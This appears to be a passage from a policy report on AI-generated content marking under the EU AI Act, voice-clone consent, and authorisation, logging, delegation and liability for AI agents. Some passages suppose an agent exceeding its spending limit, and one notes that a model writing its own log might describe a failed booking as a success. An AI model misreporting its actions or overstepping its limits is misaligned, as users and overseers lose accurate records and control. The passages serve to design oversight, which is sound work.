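Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some marking compulsory. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, a few days after a set of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. They now require the following:

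- **Companies that provide generators** must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that computers can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- **Businesses that use AI** must label the deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless an exception applies.
- **Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems** must make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

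The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that only the marking rule came with extra time. That time has now run out. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, fills in the technical details and says that signatories may find it easier to show that they comply. Under the main commitments, quoted in IPTC (2026), signatories use both signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark, and may also keep a log or a fingerprint of what they generate. They also offer the public a free way to detect their marks. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code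 combines several techniques because none is currently enough on its own.

Anyone checking a clip of unknown origin still has to try one company's detector after another. In August, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a shared way of finding the right detector. If the Commission decides that the code is inadequate, the July amendments let it set common rules.

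Article 50 does not require a company to show that the person it imitates agreed. The amendments mention "demonstration of consent", but only in a passage about systems intended to make intimate images or recordings of identifiable people. Since 2 December the Act has banned such systems unless the person shown explicitly consents. A publisher that clones a narrator's voice without permission could therefore comply with Article 50 by marking and labelling the audiobook, though it would probably break data protection law.

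### What an agent should record

An agent's log should at least separate the principal from the agent, as the "act" entry in a token does. Even with that, a useful record could be quite short. In this invented example, the airline didn't check the traveller's price limit:

| Field | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Customer 4821 | Identifies whose money the agent spent |
| Agent and version | Travel agent 3.2 | An update may have changed its behaviour |
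| Permission identifier | Permission 77 | Leads to the limits in force at the time, even if he changed them later |
| Action | Buy a ticket to Lisbon for €320 | Lets someone compare the purchase with the limits |
| Time | 8 December 2026, 14:05 UTC | Shows whether he had already cancelled |
| Result | Ticket issued, order 9F2 | Separates a purchase from a failed attempt |
| Approval | None | Shows whether he accepted this particular fare |

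If he did approve the fare, the log should keep the exact text on his screen, because a "yes" is poor evidence if the screen omitted the price. The log should also include refused and failed actions, since ten blocked attempts to exceed a limit suggest that something is wrong with the agent.

Ordinary software should write these entries when the agent calls a tool. If the language model wrote them, it might leave out a step or describe a failed booking as a success.

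The traveller shouldn't have to rely on the agent company's log alone, because he may be in dispute with that company. Signed receipts would give him evidence of his own. One would record his instruction and its limits, and another, signed by the airline, would record what the airline sold. Payment mandates already provide much of this evidence for purchases. An agent that sends an email or changes a calendar usually leaves no such receipt, although a rude email to a client could harm the traveller more than a bad fare.

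The agent also has to disclose itself to the airline, or the airline can't log it. A signed message works better here than Content Credentials do on social media, because an airline can refuse an order without a valid signature, whereas people will still watch a video that has lost its manifest. The order also isn't compressed on its way to the airline, so it doesn't need a watermark.

### Making changes to a log detectable

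A company that keeps its own log can edit it. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing a check value for each record from that record and the check value before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous check value and *H* is a hash function. A toy version can use prices as the records. It multiplies the previous check value by 31, adds the new price and keeps the last three digits, starting from a check value of zero.

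| Record | True price | Check value | Altered price | New check value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | €320 | 320 | €290 | 290 |
| Hotel deposit | €45 | 965 | €45 | 035 |
| Seat | €15 | 930 | €15 | 100 |

If the agent company changes the recorded flight price from €320 to €290 to hide that the agent broke the limit, every later check value changes too, and the last one becomes 100 instead of 930. A cheat could easily find other changes that bring the last value back to 930 with this toy function, but that is practically impossible with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

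The company could still recalculate the whole chain after altering it. To guard against this, it has to give the latest check value to someone else, for example in each receipt it sends the traveller. If his receipt has 930 and the company's log now ends in 100, he knows the log has changed since.

A hash chain can't show that the records were true when the company wrote them, or that it wrote down everything. He could check the price of the flight with the airline, which has its own record. The chain is most useful for events that only the agent company recorded, such as what appeared on his screen before he approved.

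### The privacy cost

A complete log of an agent's work could reveal the traveller's medical appointments, debts and religion, and whom he sees at weekends. It would also include information about people who never agreed to be recorded, such as the friend whose email the agent read to find a date for dinner. A thief or a hostile lawyer could use this information against them.

Consent records carry a similar risk. Speechify's record contains a clear recording of a person's voice and is tied to a request that gave their full name. Anyone who stole it would have some of what they needed to clone the person's voice.

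Selective disclosure would reduce the harm. The log could store each field separately and put only a hash of each field in the hash chain. In a dispute about the fare, the traveller would reveal the price and keep his clinic appointment hidden, and the airline could check that the price matched its hash. Each field needs random characters added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every likely price and see which one matched.

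This works only if the traveller can freely choose what to reveal. An insurer might refuse to pay until he hands over everything, and a court can order him to. He could show only the entries that help him, so the other side needs to see at least how many entries exist in total. Even with every field hidden, the times of the entries might show when he sleeps and when he is abroad.

Retention limits are simpler. The agent company could delete the details of a trip once the time for refunds and complaints has passed, and keep only the hashes so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. But people often notice problems late. If a traveller first spots an unwanted parking subscription after a year, a company that deletes records after 90 days can no longer show what the agent agreed to. The company may have little incentive to keep records longer, since they could be evidence against it.

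Some records should therefore last longer than others. The company could delete searches and abandoned bookings quickly, but keep the record of a subscription until some time after it ends. It could also send the traveller a copy before deleting anything. He would then have to keep that copy safe, including from anyone else who uses his phone.

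## Passing permission on

ElevenLabs requires a narrator to make any higher-quality "professional" clone of her voice on her own account and pass the voice check herself. She can then share the clone with a publisher. The publisher can't make it for her, even if she agrees. This is stricter than consent requires, but it leaves her in control of the clone.

### Sharing from the owner's account

The narrator shares her clone by sending a link. ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* explains that she can restrict the link to a list of email addresses. If she leaves the list blank, anyone with the link can use her voice. When she stops sharing, everyone who saved the voice loses access, unless she published it in the Voice Library with a notice period.

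By contrast, a clone made from an uploaded consent recording at OpenAI stays in the publisher's account, and a HeyGen avatar stays with the customer who ordered it. The person copied can decide whether to consent at the start but has very little control afterwards.

ElevenLabs' rule is less convenient for both sides. The narrator needs a paid plan, because the free and cheapest plans don't include professional clones. The publisher has to trust her not to withdraw a privately shared voice halfway through a book, or get her to promise in a contract that she won't.

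The rule also doesn't cover instant clones, for which a ticked box was enough when Consumer Reports tested ElevenLabs in early 2025. A publisher could use an instant clone of someone else in its own productions, but it couldn't share the clone outside its workspace, according to ElevenLabs' *Who has access to my voices?*

### Customers who have customers

Suppose the narrator shares her voice with a company that sells phone-answering software, and 500 plumbing firms buy the software. ElevenLabs lets the company's software request speech in her voice, so each firm can type in whatever it wants the voice to say.

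| | What they do with the voice | What the narrator can see |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Hosts the clone and generates the speech | Usage figures for her voice |
| Software company | Builds the voice into its product | The email address she put on her list |
| Plumbing firm | Writes what the voice says | Nothing, unless the software company tells her |
| Callers | Hear the voice, and may record it | Nothing, unless a recording reaches her |

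She loses track of how her voice is used once the software company passes it on. ElevenLabs receives every sentence, but all the requests come from the software company's account, so ElevenLabs may not know which plumber wrote each one. She can still stop sharing her voice, but that would cut off 499 firms that did nothing wrong along with the one that uses it to threaten late payers.

Contracts can also require later parties to keep the narrator's terms. Under a SAG-AFTRA (2024) agreement covering a general voice model made with performers' recordings, anyone who buys the model must sign a promise to keep the same terms, including further payments to the performers. A developer that doesn't obtain this promise commits a "substantial breach". That clause deals with a sale of the model, so the narrator would need a similar one for the plumbing firms, and someone to check that they obeyed it.

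Employers and estates often hold permission to use another person's likeness. An employee who agrees to appear as an avatar in her company's training videos hasn't necessarily agreed to let a sister company use the avatar, but the file is in her employer's account, so her employer may be able to share it without asking her.

The own-voice rule can't work when an estate gives permission, because the speaker is dead and can't read out a phrase. ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace, for example, offers the voice of Mark Twain. It licenses such voices through the rights holders, according to AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches a new "Iconic Marketplace" for licensing AI generated celebrity voices* (2025), so the platform has to check who owns the rights instead of who is speaking.

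### Agents that call other agents

Sub-delegation happens when someone who has received a permission passes on all or part of it. A travel agent program might call a hotel agent, which calls a payment agent. The traveller chose only the first and may not know the others exist.

There are good reasons to divide the work. A hotel agent may know more about hotels, and an agent that hires a car doesn't need to know where the traveller is having dinner. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a system for this and illustrate it with a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris:

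1. The traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 and permission to delegate.
2. The coordinator gives a flight agent a limit of $1,500, but only to hold seats, not to pay for them. Other agents hold hotel rooms and restaurant tables.
3. The traveller sees the whole plan and can change it.
4. Once he approves, the coordinator cancels the permissions to hold things and issues new ones to pay, with more precise amounts.

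This works well because no agent can spend anything until the traveller has seen what the trip costs, but it depends on suppliers that will hold a booking for free.

### Each permission must fit inside the last

An agent shouldn't be able to give away more than it received. Each permission in the chain must therefore be a subset of the one before it:

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

Here *P*₀ is what the traveller allowed the travel agent to do, *P*₁ is what the travel agent passed to the hotel agent, and *P*₂ is what the hotel agent passed to the payment agent. For a short trip to Portugal, they might look like this:

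| | Travel agent (*P*₀) | Hotel agent (*P*₁) | Payment agent (*P*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Book a hotel and a train | Book a hotel | Pay one named hotel |
| Place | Portugal | Lisbon | That hotel |
| Most it may spend | €300 | €180 | €172 |
| Expiry | Friday | Wednesday | In ten minutes |

The rule applies to each row separately, so the hotel agent can't accept a lower price limit in exchange for an extra week. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity, a permission fails the check if it widens the scope, raises the budget or extends the expiry.

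South describes tokens that an agent can narrow by itself, without contacting the company that issued them. One kind, a macaroon, contains a list of restrictions and a check value. To add the restriction *cₙ*, the agent computes a new check value from the old one:

*sₙ* = *MAC*(*sₙ₋₁*, *cₙ*)

*MAC* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The travel agent adds "Lisbon only" and passes on the new value *sₙ* but not *sₙ₋₁*. The hotel agent can add more restrictions, but it can't remove "Lisbon only" without *sₙ₋₁*. The service that made the original token knows the secret starting value, so it can check the whole series by recomputing it.

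It isn't always obvious which of two permissions is narrower. "A hotel in Lisbon" has fewer words than "a refundable hotel in Lisbon", but it allows more. Subramanian and Sengupta note that the test for narrowness depends on the field, so hotels and agent companies would have to agree on terms such as "refundable" before software could compare permissions.

### Splitting €300

The subset rule doesn't limit total spending. If the travel agent has a limit of €300 and gives a hotel agent and a train agent €300 each, both permissions satisfy the rule because neither exceeds the travel agent's own limit. But the three agents can now spend €900 in total.

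Splitting €300 between them, as €180 and €120, is safe only if somebody also reduces what the travel agent can spend.

| | Hotel agent | Train agent | Travel agent keeps | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the limit | €300 | €300 | €300 | €900 |
| Smaller limits, nothing deducted | €180 | €120 | €300 | €600 |
| Smaller limits, both deducted | €180 | €120 | €0 | €300 |

The amount the travel agent keeps, *k*, plus the amounts it passes on, *b*₁ and *b*₂, must not exceed the budget *B*, so *k* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ *B*. Checking that each amount is below *B* isn't enough.

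Copying a permission is harmless if using it doesn't deplete it. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a coordinating agent gives each helper a restricted copy of its token and keeps the broader original. That is fine for reading project files, which any number of agents can do. Two publishers can likewise use the same voice clone at once without interfering with each other. Cloning platforms have therefore never had to solve the problem of copying permissions that are depleted by use, so agent companies can't borrow a solution from them.

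Some agent systems already take a helper's allowance out of the hiring agent's budget instead of giving the helper a copy of that agent's limit. *Concordat* (2026) describes one such system. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with €300 could have given a helper minus €100 and ended up with €400. The developers have fixed this. *AESP* (2026) reserves each helper's limit from the remaining budget of the agent above it.

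Lost messages can cause overspending even when the budget was split correctly. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a failure that would look like this in the Lisbon example. The hotel agent sends a €180 payment but never gets a reply. The travel agent assumes the payment failed, takes back the €180 and gives it to the train agent, which spends it on top of its own €120. Then the hotel payment goes through, bringing the total to €480.

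The proposed remedy is to keep the €180 reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed, however long that takes. In tests that included crashes, repeated messages and late payments, spending stayed within the budget. The traveller might miss a cheap train while his money is reserved, but that is better than paying for things he can't afford. The guarantee also requires every payment to go through a gateway that enforces the reservations.

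For a €300 trip, a payment card with a €300 limit would cap total spending in much the same way, provided that every agent has to use it. Permission standards don't yet track the total spent. Kumar's August draft for OAuth includes narrowing but explicitly excludes "budget ledgers", and Zhu and Wang point out that *AIP* caps each token without tracking the total.

### Recording each step

The "act" entry in a token, which names the agent acting for a person, can contain another "act" entry. When the payment agent contacts the hotel, its token might include this:

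```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "hotel-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the agent making the request, and the earlier agents are nested inside it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier names as "informational only". The hotel can read the names but can't see the limits each agent passed on.

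*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record. Each time one agent delegates to another, the authorisation server adds a signed entry recording the two agents, the time and, optionally, the limits. The delegating agent should sign the entry too, so that it can't later deny delegating and a hacked server can't invent the entry. The server can also pause to ask the traveller. The draft recommends this when an agent is new to him, the action is risky or the request crosses into another company's systems.

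In the draft's minimal version, which omits the optional parts, an entry doesn't include the limits for that step. The hotel sees only the final token's scope, so it would have to rely on the server for assurance that nobody had widened the permission along the way.

Even the draft's own example shows how hard narrowing is to check. One agent receives permission for "cart_op" and passes on permission for "inventory_check". A person can guess that checking stock is part of managing a shopping cart, but a program that compares the two rules literally would find that the second allows something the first doesn't.

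Longer chains also make tokens larger. Each entry typically adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five steps could add as much as 5 KB. Many web servers accept only about 8 KB of such data per request. Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of five steps, and *AIP* sets its default at three.

Liu and colleagues' proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and its first version expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it. One of its many competitors, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), would let an agent sign a narrower token itself instead of asking the server. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that a participant at a June meeting counted 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on how delegation should work. Others at the meeting complained that people were proposing solutions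 before agreeing on the problem.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), a related document that is much further along, defines how to carry a user's identity and permissions from one company's systems to another's. By August it was with the IETF's editors, the last stage before publication. It doesn't define a signed record of every agent along the way, the gap Liu and colleagues want to fill.

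### Cancelling the whole chain

If the traveller dismisses his travel agent, the hotel and payment agents should stop too. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, cancelling any permission in the chain invalidates all those below it, but the hotel still has to be told about the cancellation. A single server can cancel all the tokens it issued, but it can't cancel tokens in another company's systems.

The hotel could check every link before accepting a booking, as *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires. This is the safest method, but it adds delay, and Liu and colleagues concede it may be impractical across companies. They also allow tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes, or messages between servers when somebody cancels.

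Short-lived tokens help less if the time limit restarts with each delegation. Suppose three agents in a chain each get a 15-minute token, and none of them learns that the traveller has cancelled. If every token must expire no later than the one before it in the chain, all three agents stop within 15 minutes. If each token gets its own 15 minutes, and each agent delegates just before its token expires, the last agent could still be working nearly 45 minutes after the cancellation.

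South, who called this kind of revocation "largely unsolved" in 2025, suggests limiting how many times a permission can be used as well as how long it lasts. An agent with permission to make one hotel booking can make only one unwanted booking, however late the revocation reaches it.

Cancelling permission is harder still when agents share another agent. The hotel agent and the train agent may use the same payment agent. If the traveller cancels only the hotel, the payment agent should lose permission to pay for the hotel but keep permission to pay for the train. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to cancel one link and keep the others. Liu and colleagues' draft covers only straight chains and leaves cases like this for later.

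Shutting down everything below a cancelled link can therefore stop work the traveller still wants. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can also fail to stop a payment or reservation that has already left the chain.

### Permission from the source

ElevenLabs' own-voice rule transfers well to agents. The traveller's account with the company that issues his agents' tokens corresponds to the narrator's account. If the hotel agent has to get its permission from that company, the traveller can see the permission in a list and cancel it without the travel agent's help. A token that works only with the hotel agent's secret key corresponds to the narrator's list of email addresses, while a token that works for whoever holds it is more like a sharing link with the list left blank.

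Uploading a recording of someone else's consent is a poor model for authorising agents. The equivalent would be a travel agent sending the hotel a screenshot or message saying that the traveller had agreed. The agent making the booking would be supplying the evidence of consent, and the hotel couldn't tell whether the traveller had since changed his mind.

A signed chain of permissions is far better than a screenshot, because the hotel can check the signatures and any limits they cover. But if the hotel never checks whether the permissions are still valid, the chain, like an old consent recording, shows that the traveller agreed once but not that the permission still stands.

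If the traveller keeps control, he could also be asked about many agents he has never heard of. *AESP* makes the person sign for every new helper, which might be reasonable for a company's bank account but would be tiring on a weekend trip. Liu and colleagues let a user approve a pattern in advance. For example, the traveller could allow his travel agent to use any hotel agent from two companies he trusts, for up to €180 in total, and the server would ask him only about requests outside those limits.

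## Who answers when permission is exceeded

If a publisher uses a clone of a narrator's voice in an advert she never agreed to, she can sue the publisher and perhaps the platform that made the clone. She owes nothing to the people who heard the advert. If a traveller's AI agent buys a ticket he never agreed to, he may owe the airline the fare, and would then have to try to recover it from the agent's provider.

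The ticket purchase is harder to undo because somebody else has relied on it. A court can order the publisher to stop using the clone and pay damages without taking anything from an innocent person. Cancelling the ticket hurts an airline that may have turned away another passenger to keep the seat. In the European Union, consumers' right to return most goods they buy online within 14 days doesn't cover plane tickets.

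The narrator may still suffer the more lasting harm. A refund reverses the traveller's loss, but a clip of her voice recommending a diet pill can keep circulating after she wins in court.

### What Lovo told two actors

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, one of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested. On 10 July 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). He had to assume that the actors' allegations were true because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before trial.

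The actors allege that Lovo approached them through Fiverr, a freelancing website, without identifying itself. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom they believe to be Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage to record what he described as test scripts for radio adverts. He told her that the recordings would stay inside the company and would "not require rights of any sort". She earned $400. In May 2020 a Lovo employee with an anonymous account told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee, got one, and delivered the recordings for $1,200.

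The two later heard a podcast with an artificial narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked on the podcast, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling it as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". The actors believe Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and may have appeared in thousands of projects. When their lawyers complained in 2023, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned" and that it had removed both voices, but the actors say the voices stayed available.

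Lovo's terms promised paying customers full commercial rights to whatever they generated, so the podcast's makers had some reason to think they had bought all the rights they needed. ScotRail had similar reason to think so when it bought its synthetic announcer.

### Which claims survived

Pollock Cohen, the actors' law firm, lists the surviving claims in *Voice Actors Can Pursue Some Claims Over AI Voiceovers, US Court Says* (2025). The claims rest mostly on contract and New York law.

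| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's staff had plausibly agreed to limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | These sections cover commercial use of a person's voice without consent |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | The actors adequately alleged deceptive practices |
| Copyright: Sage's own recordings | Survived | Lovo allegedly used the recordings themselves in presentations |
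| Copyright: training | Failed, but the actors could try again | The complaint didn't adequately explain how training infringed their rights |
| Copyright: cloned speech | Failed | Copyright in a recording doesn't cover new sounds that imitate it |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The actors' voices weren't serving as trademarks |

The contract claim is the most useful for other narrators because it rested on a few chat messages. Lovo argued that the restrictions had no end date, so New York law required a signed written contract, and that the messages didn't identify Lovo. Oetken answered that the law accepts "any symbol" as a signature if the sender means to be bound. Lovo's staff had sent the messages, so the company was bound by them even though the staff hid their names. A narrator who asks "what will you use this for?" before handing over her recordings may therefore be creating an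 enforceable limit, though Oetken left the final decision on these messages for later.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the revised training claim, calling it "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored" (MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025)). He was due to hear that request on 16 June 2026, but Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and its assets go to creditors, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May.

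Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The voice actors suing Lovo had hoped to sue on behalf of everyone whose voice it used without permission, and Lovo once advertised that its software was built from "1000s of voices". If those assets were shared among just 1,000 people, each would get about $245 before legal costs.

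Lovo had collected the recordings itself, so the case is little guide to what happens when a customer lies to the platform. The customer is then the obvious person to sue, if the speaker can find him. The platform's liability may depend on what it knew and on which state's replica law applies. The platform might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services in the United States from liability for content that somebody else provides. It would argue that the customer wrote the script, and the speaker would answer that the platform's software produced the voice. How far Section 230 covers AI-generated speech remains disputed.

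### When a program makes a contract

A program has no money, so a court has to find a person or company to answer for what it does. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, uses "electronic agent" only to mean a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. A traveller therefore can't escape a purchase just by pointing out that software made it.

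Treating an AI agent as a tool could leave its user worse off than if he had used a human assistant. Suppose the agent buys a €900 ticket, against his orders, from an airline that has never dealt with him. If a human assistant had done this, he could argue that she had no actual authority, and no apparent authority because he had done nothing to make the airline think she could buy it. If he was right, he would owe nothing. The airline could then claim against the assistant, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly guarantees that she has the authority to do so.

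Software can't give a guarantee. If the software is only the traveller's tool, he looks more like a buyer who pressed the wrong button, and that buyer usually has to pay. Courts might instead apply the rules for human agents, since pressing a button is a poor comparison for a program that chooses the airline and the fare itself.

The traveller can also bind himself afterwards. If he learns the important facts about an unauthorised purchase and accepts it anyway, he has ratified it, and the law treats it as authorised from the start. Taking the flight would normally be enough. He can't ratify half the deal by keeping the seat and paying only €300 for a €900 ticket. If he doesn't want the ticket, he should object quickly and not check in.

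### The rule on errors

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with somebody else's software. If a shopper types 100 instead of 10 on an automated website, she can get out of the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but giving her a page to confirm the quantity will usually defeat her claim.

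The rule is little help to someone whose own agent made the mistake, because it covers an error "made by the individual". The traveller could argue that if the agent's purchase counts as his, its error should too. But most airline websites show a review page before payment, and his agent would have clicked through it.

Otherwise he would have to rely on the general law of mistake. In the United States, one side's serious mistake can undo a contract if the other side had reason to know of it. It can be hard to say whose knowledge matters when both sides use software. Singapore's highest court dealt with this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate and the exchange cancelled the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote the software. He had not known that anyone would trade by mistake,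 so the exchange had been wrong to cancel.

Sending the spending limit with the order would make such cases simpler. If an airline's software received a €300 limit and then sold a €900 ticket, the airline could hardly deny that it had reason to know something was wrong.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for their own software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the journey, so the airline refused to refund the difference in fare.

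In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

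The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, though few are likely to disagree with it. The chatbot belonged to the airline and spoke for it. A shopping agent is a harder case because it acts for the customer but runs on software that another company built and can change. Either the customer or that company could plausibly be responsible for the agent's actions.

### Amazon and Perplexity

That question reached a federal appeals court in a dispute about whether an agent could use an online shop at all. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity was deliberately preventing it from recognising the assistant, and sued the following month. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked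 by the Platform* (2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

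The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, cancelled that order on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, asked who had entered Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the user's machine and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the assistant.

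Perplexity's lawyers argued in court that its assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. That description suits a company that wants its customers to answer for what the software does. In an earlier blog post about Amazon's letter, quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, the company had written that software was becoming "an assistant, an employee, an agent".

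Smith limited the ruling to access under the hacking laws. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. He also noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that its own servers contradicted. This could matter because Smith said that different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant might lead to a different answer. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

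That same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see passwords.

As with United's ban, a shopper's permission doesn't oblige Amazon to serve her agent. The ruling that protected Perplexity may also leave her more exposed. If she is the one using Amazon's site, she is also the one who agreed to its conditions, and Amazon could close her account for breaking them.

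### One €900 ticket

Suppose the traveller tells his agent to spend no more than €300, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for €900. The limit may have come with the order in a signed form that the airline could read, or it may have existed only in his conversation with the agent. Somebody loses €900 if he refuses to fly, or closer to €600 if he flies, since he was willing to pay €300 for the journey.

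It is reasonable for the traveller, rather than the airline, to pay when the airline could not see the limit on his agent. He chose the agent and benefits from using it, and the airline sold a real seat at its advertised price. Airlines would also be reluctant to sell to agents if customers could disown any purchase by blaming the software. The argument is weaker when the airline could read the limit, because the traveller had already done all he could to prevent the purchase.

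US federal credit card law may not protect the traveller either. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A traveller who gave his agent the card would again have to argue about what he had led the airline to believe.

The agent provider is usually in the best position to prevent the mistake, because it can test its software, see errors across all its customers and put a firm cap on the payment. When the limit was private, nobody else had a chance to stop the purchase, so the provider should normally pay. One exception is when the traveller wrote "under €300 if you can, but I must be there tonight", which does not set much of a limit. A traveller who regrets an expensive ticket might also falsely claim to have set a limit, so the provider would need a reliable log of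 his instructions.

A claim against a provider is worth no more than the provider can pay. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, sometimes at the price of the subscription. Even without a cap, a company with Lovo's assets could cover only about 400 losses of $600 each.

Making the airline pay when an agent exceeds its limit works well if the airline was able to read that limit. Suppose one agent purchase in 2,000 breaks its limit, by an average of €600. That averages 30 cents per purchase, so a check that catches nearly all of these mistakes is worth making if it costs less than that. Comparing two numbers should cost much less. If the companies handling the card checked the limit instead, the airline wouldn't need to see it and couldn't use it to raise the fare.

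If the limit was private, an airline that had to refund the ticket would be paying for a mistake it couldn't detect. It might well respond by banning agents, as United did. But a rule that protects every airline that didn't read the limit would reward those that chose not to install software for reading limits. Once a format for limits is in common use, the law could treat a limit in that format as readable, whether or not the airline read it.

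An insurer could pay the traveller quickly in both versions and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. With the same invented figures, the basic cost would be 30 cents per purchase, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. For an agent that broke its limits once in 200 purchases, the basic cost would be €3 per purchase, which would give its provider a reason to improve it.

Insurers are good at covering accidents that happen independently of each other, such as house fires in different towns, but agents' mistakes can happen all at once. If a faulty update made 10,000 agents overspend by €600 on the same morning, an insurer covering them all would owe €6 million. It would probably cap its cover, and might refuse to insure a new agent with no track record.

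| Who pays first | Airline could read the limit | Limit was private |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Pays although he told the airline his limit | Pays the airline, then claims from the provider |
| Agent provider | Pays although the airline could have refused the order | Pays for a mistake only it could have stopped |
| Airline | Pays for a check it failed to make | Pays for a mistake it couldn't detect |
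| Insurer | Pays, then recovers from the airline | Pays, then recovers from the provider |

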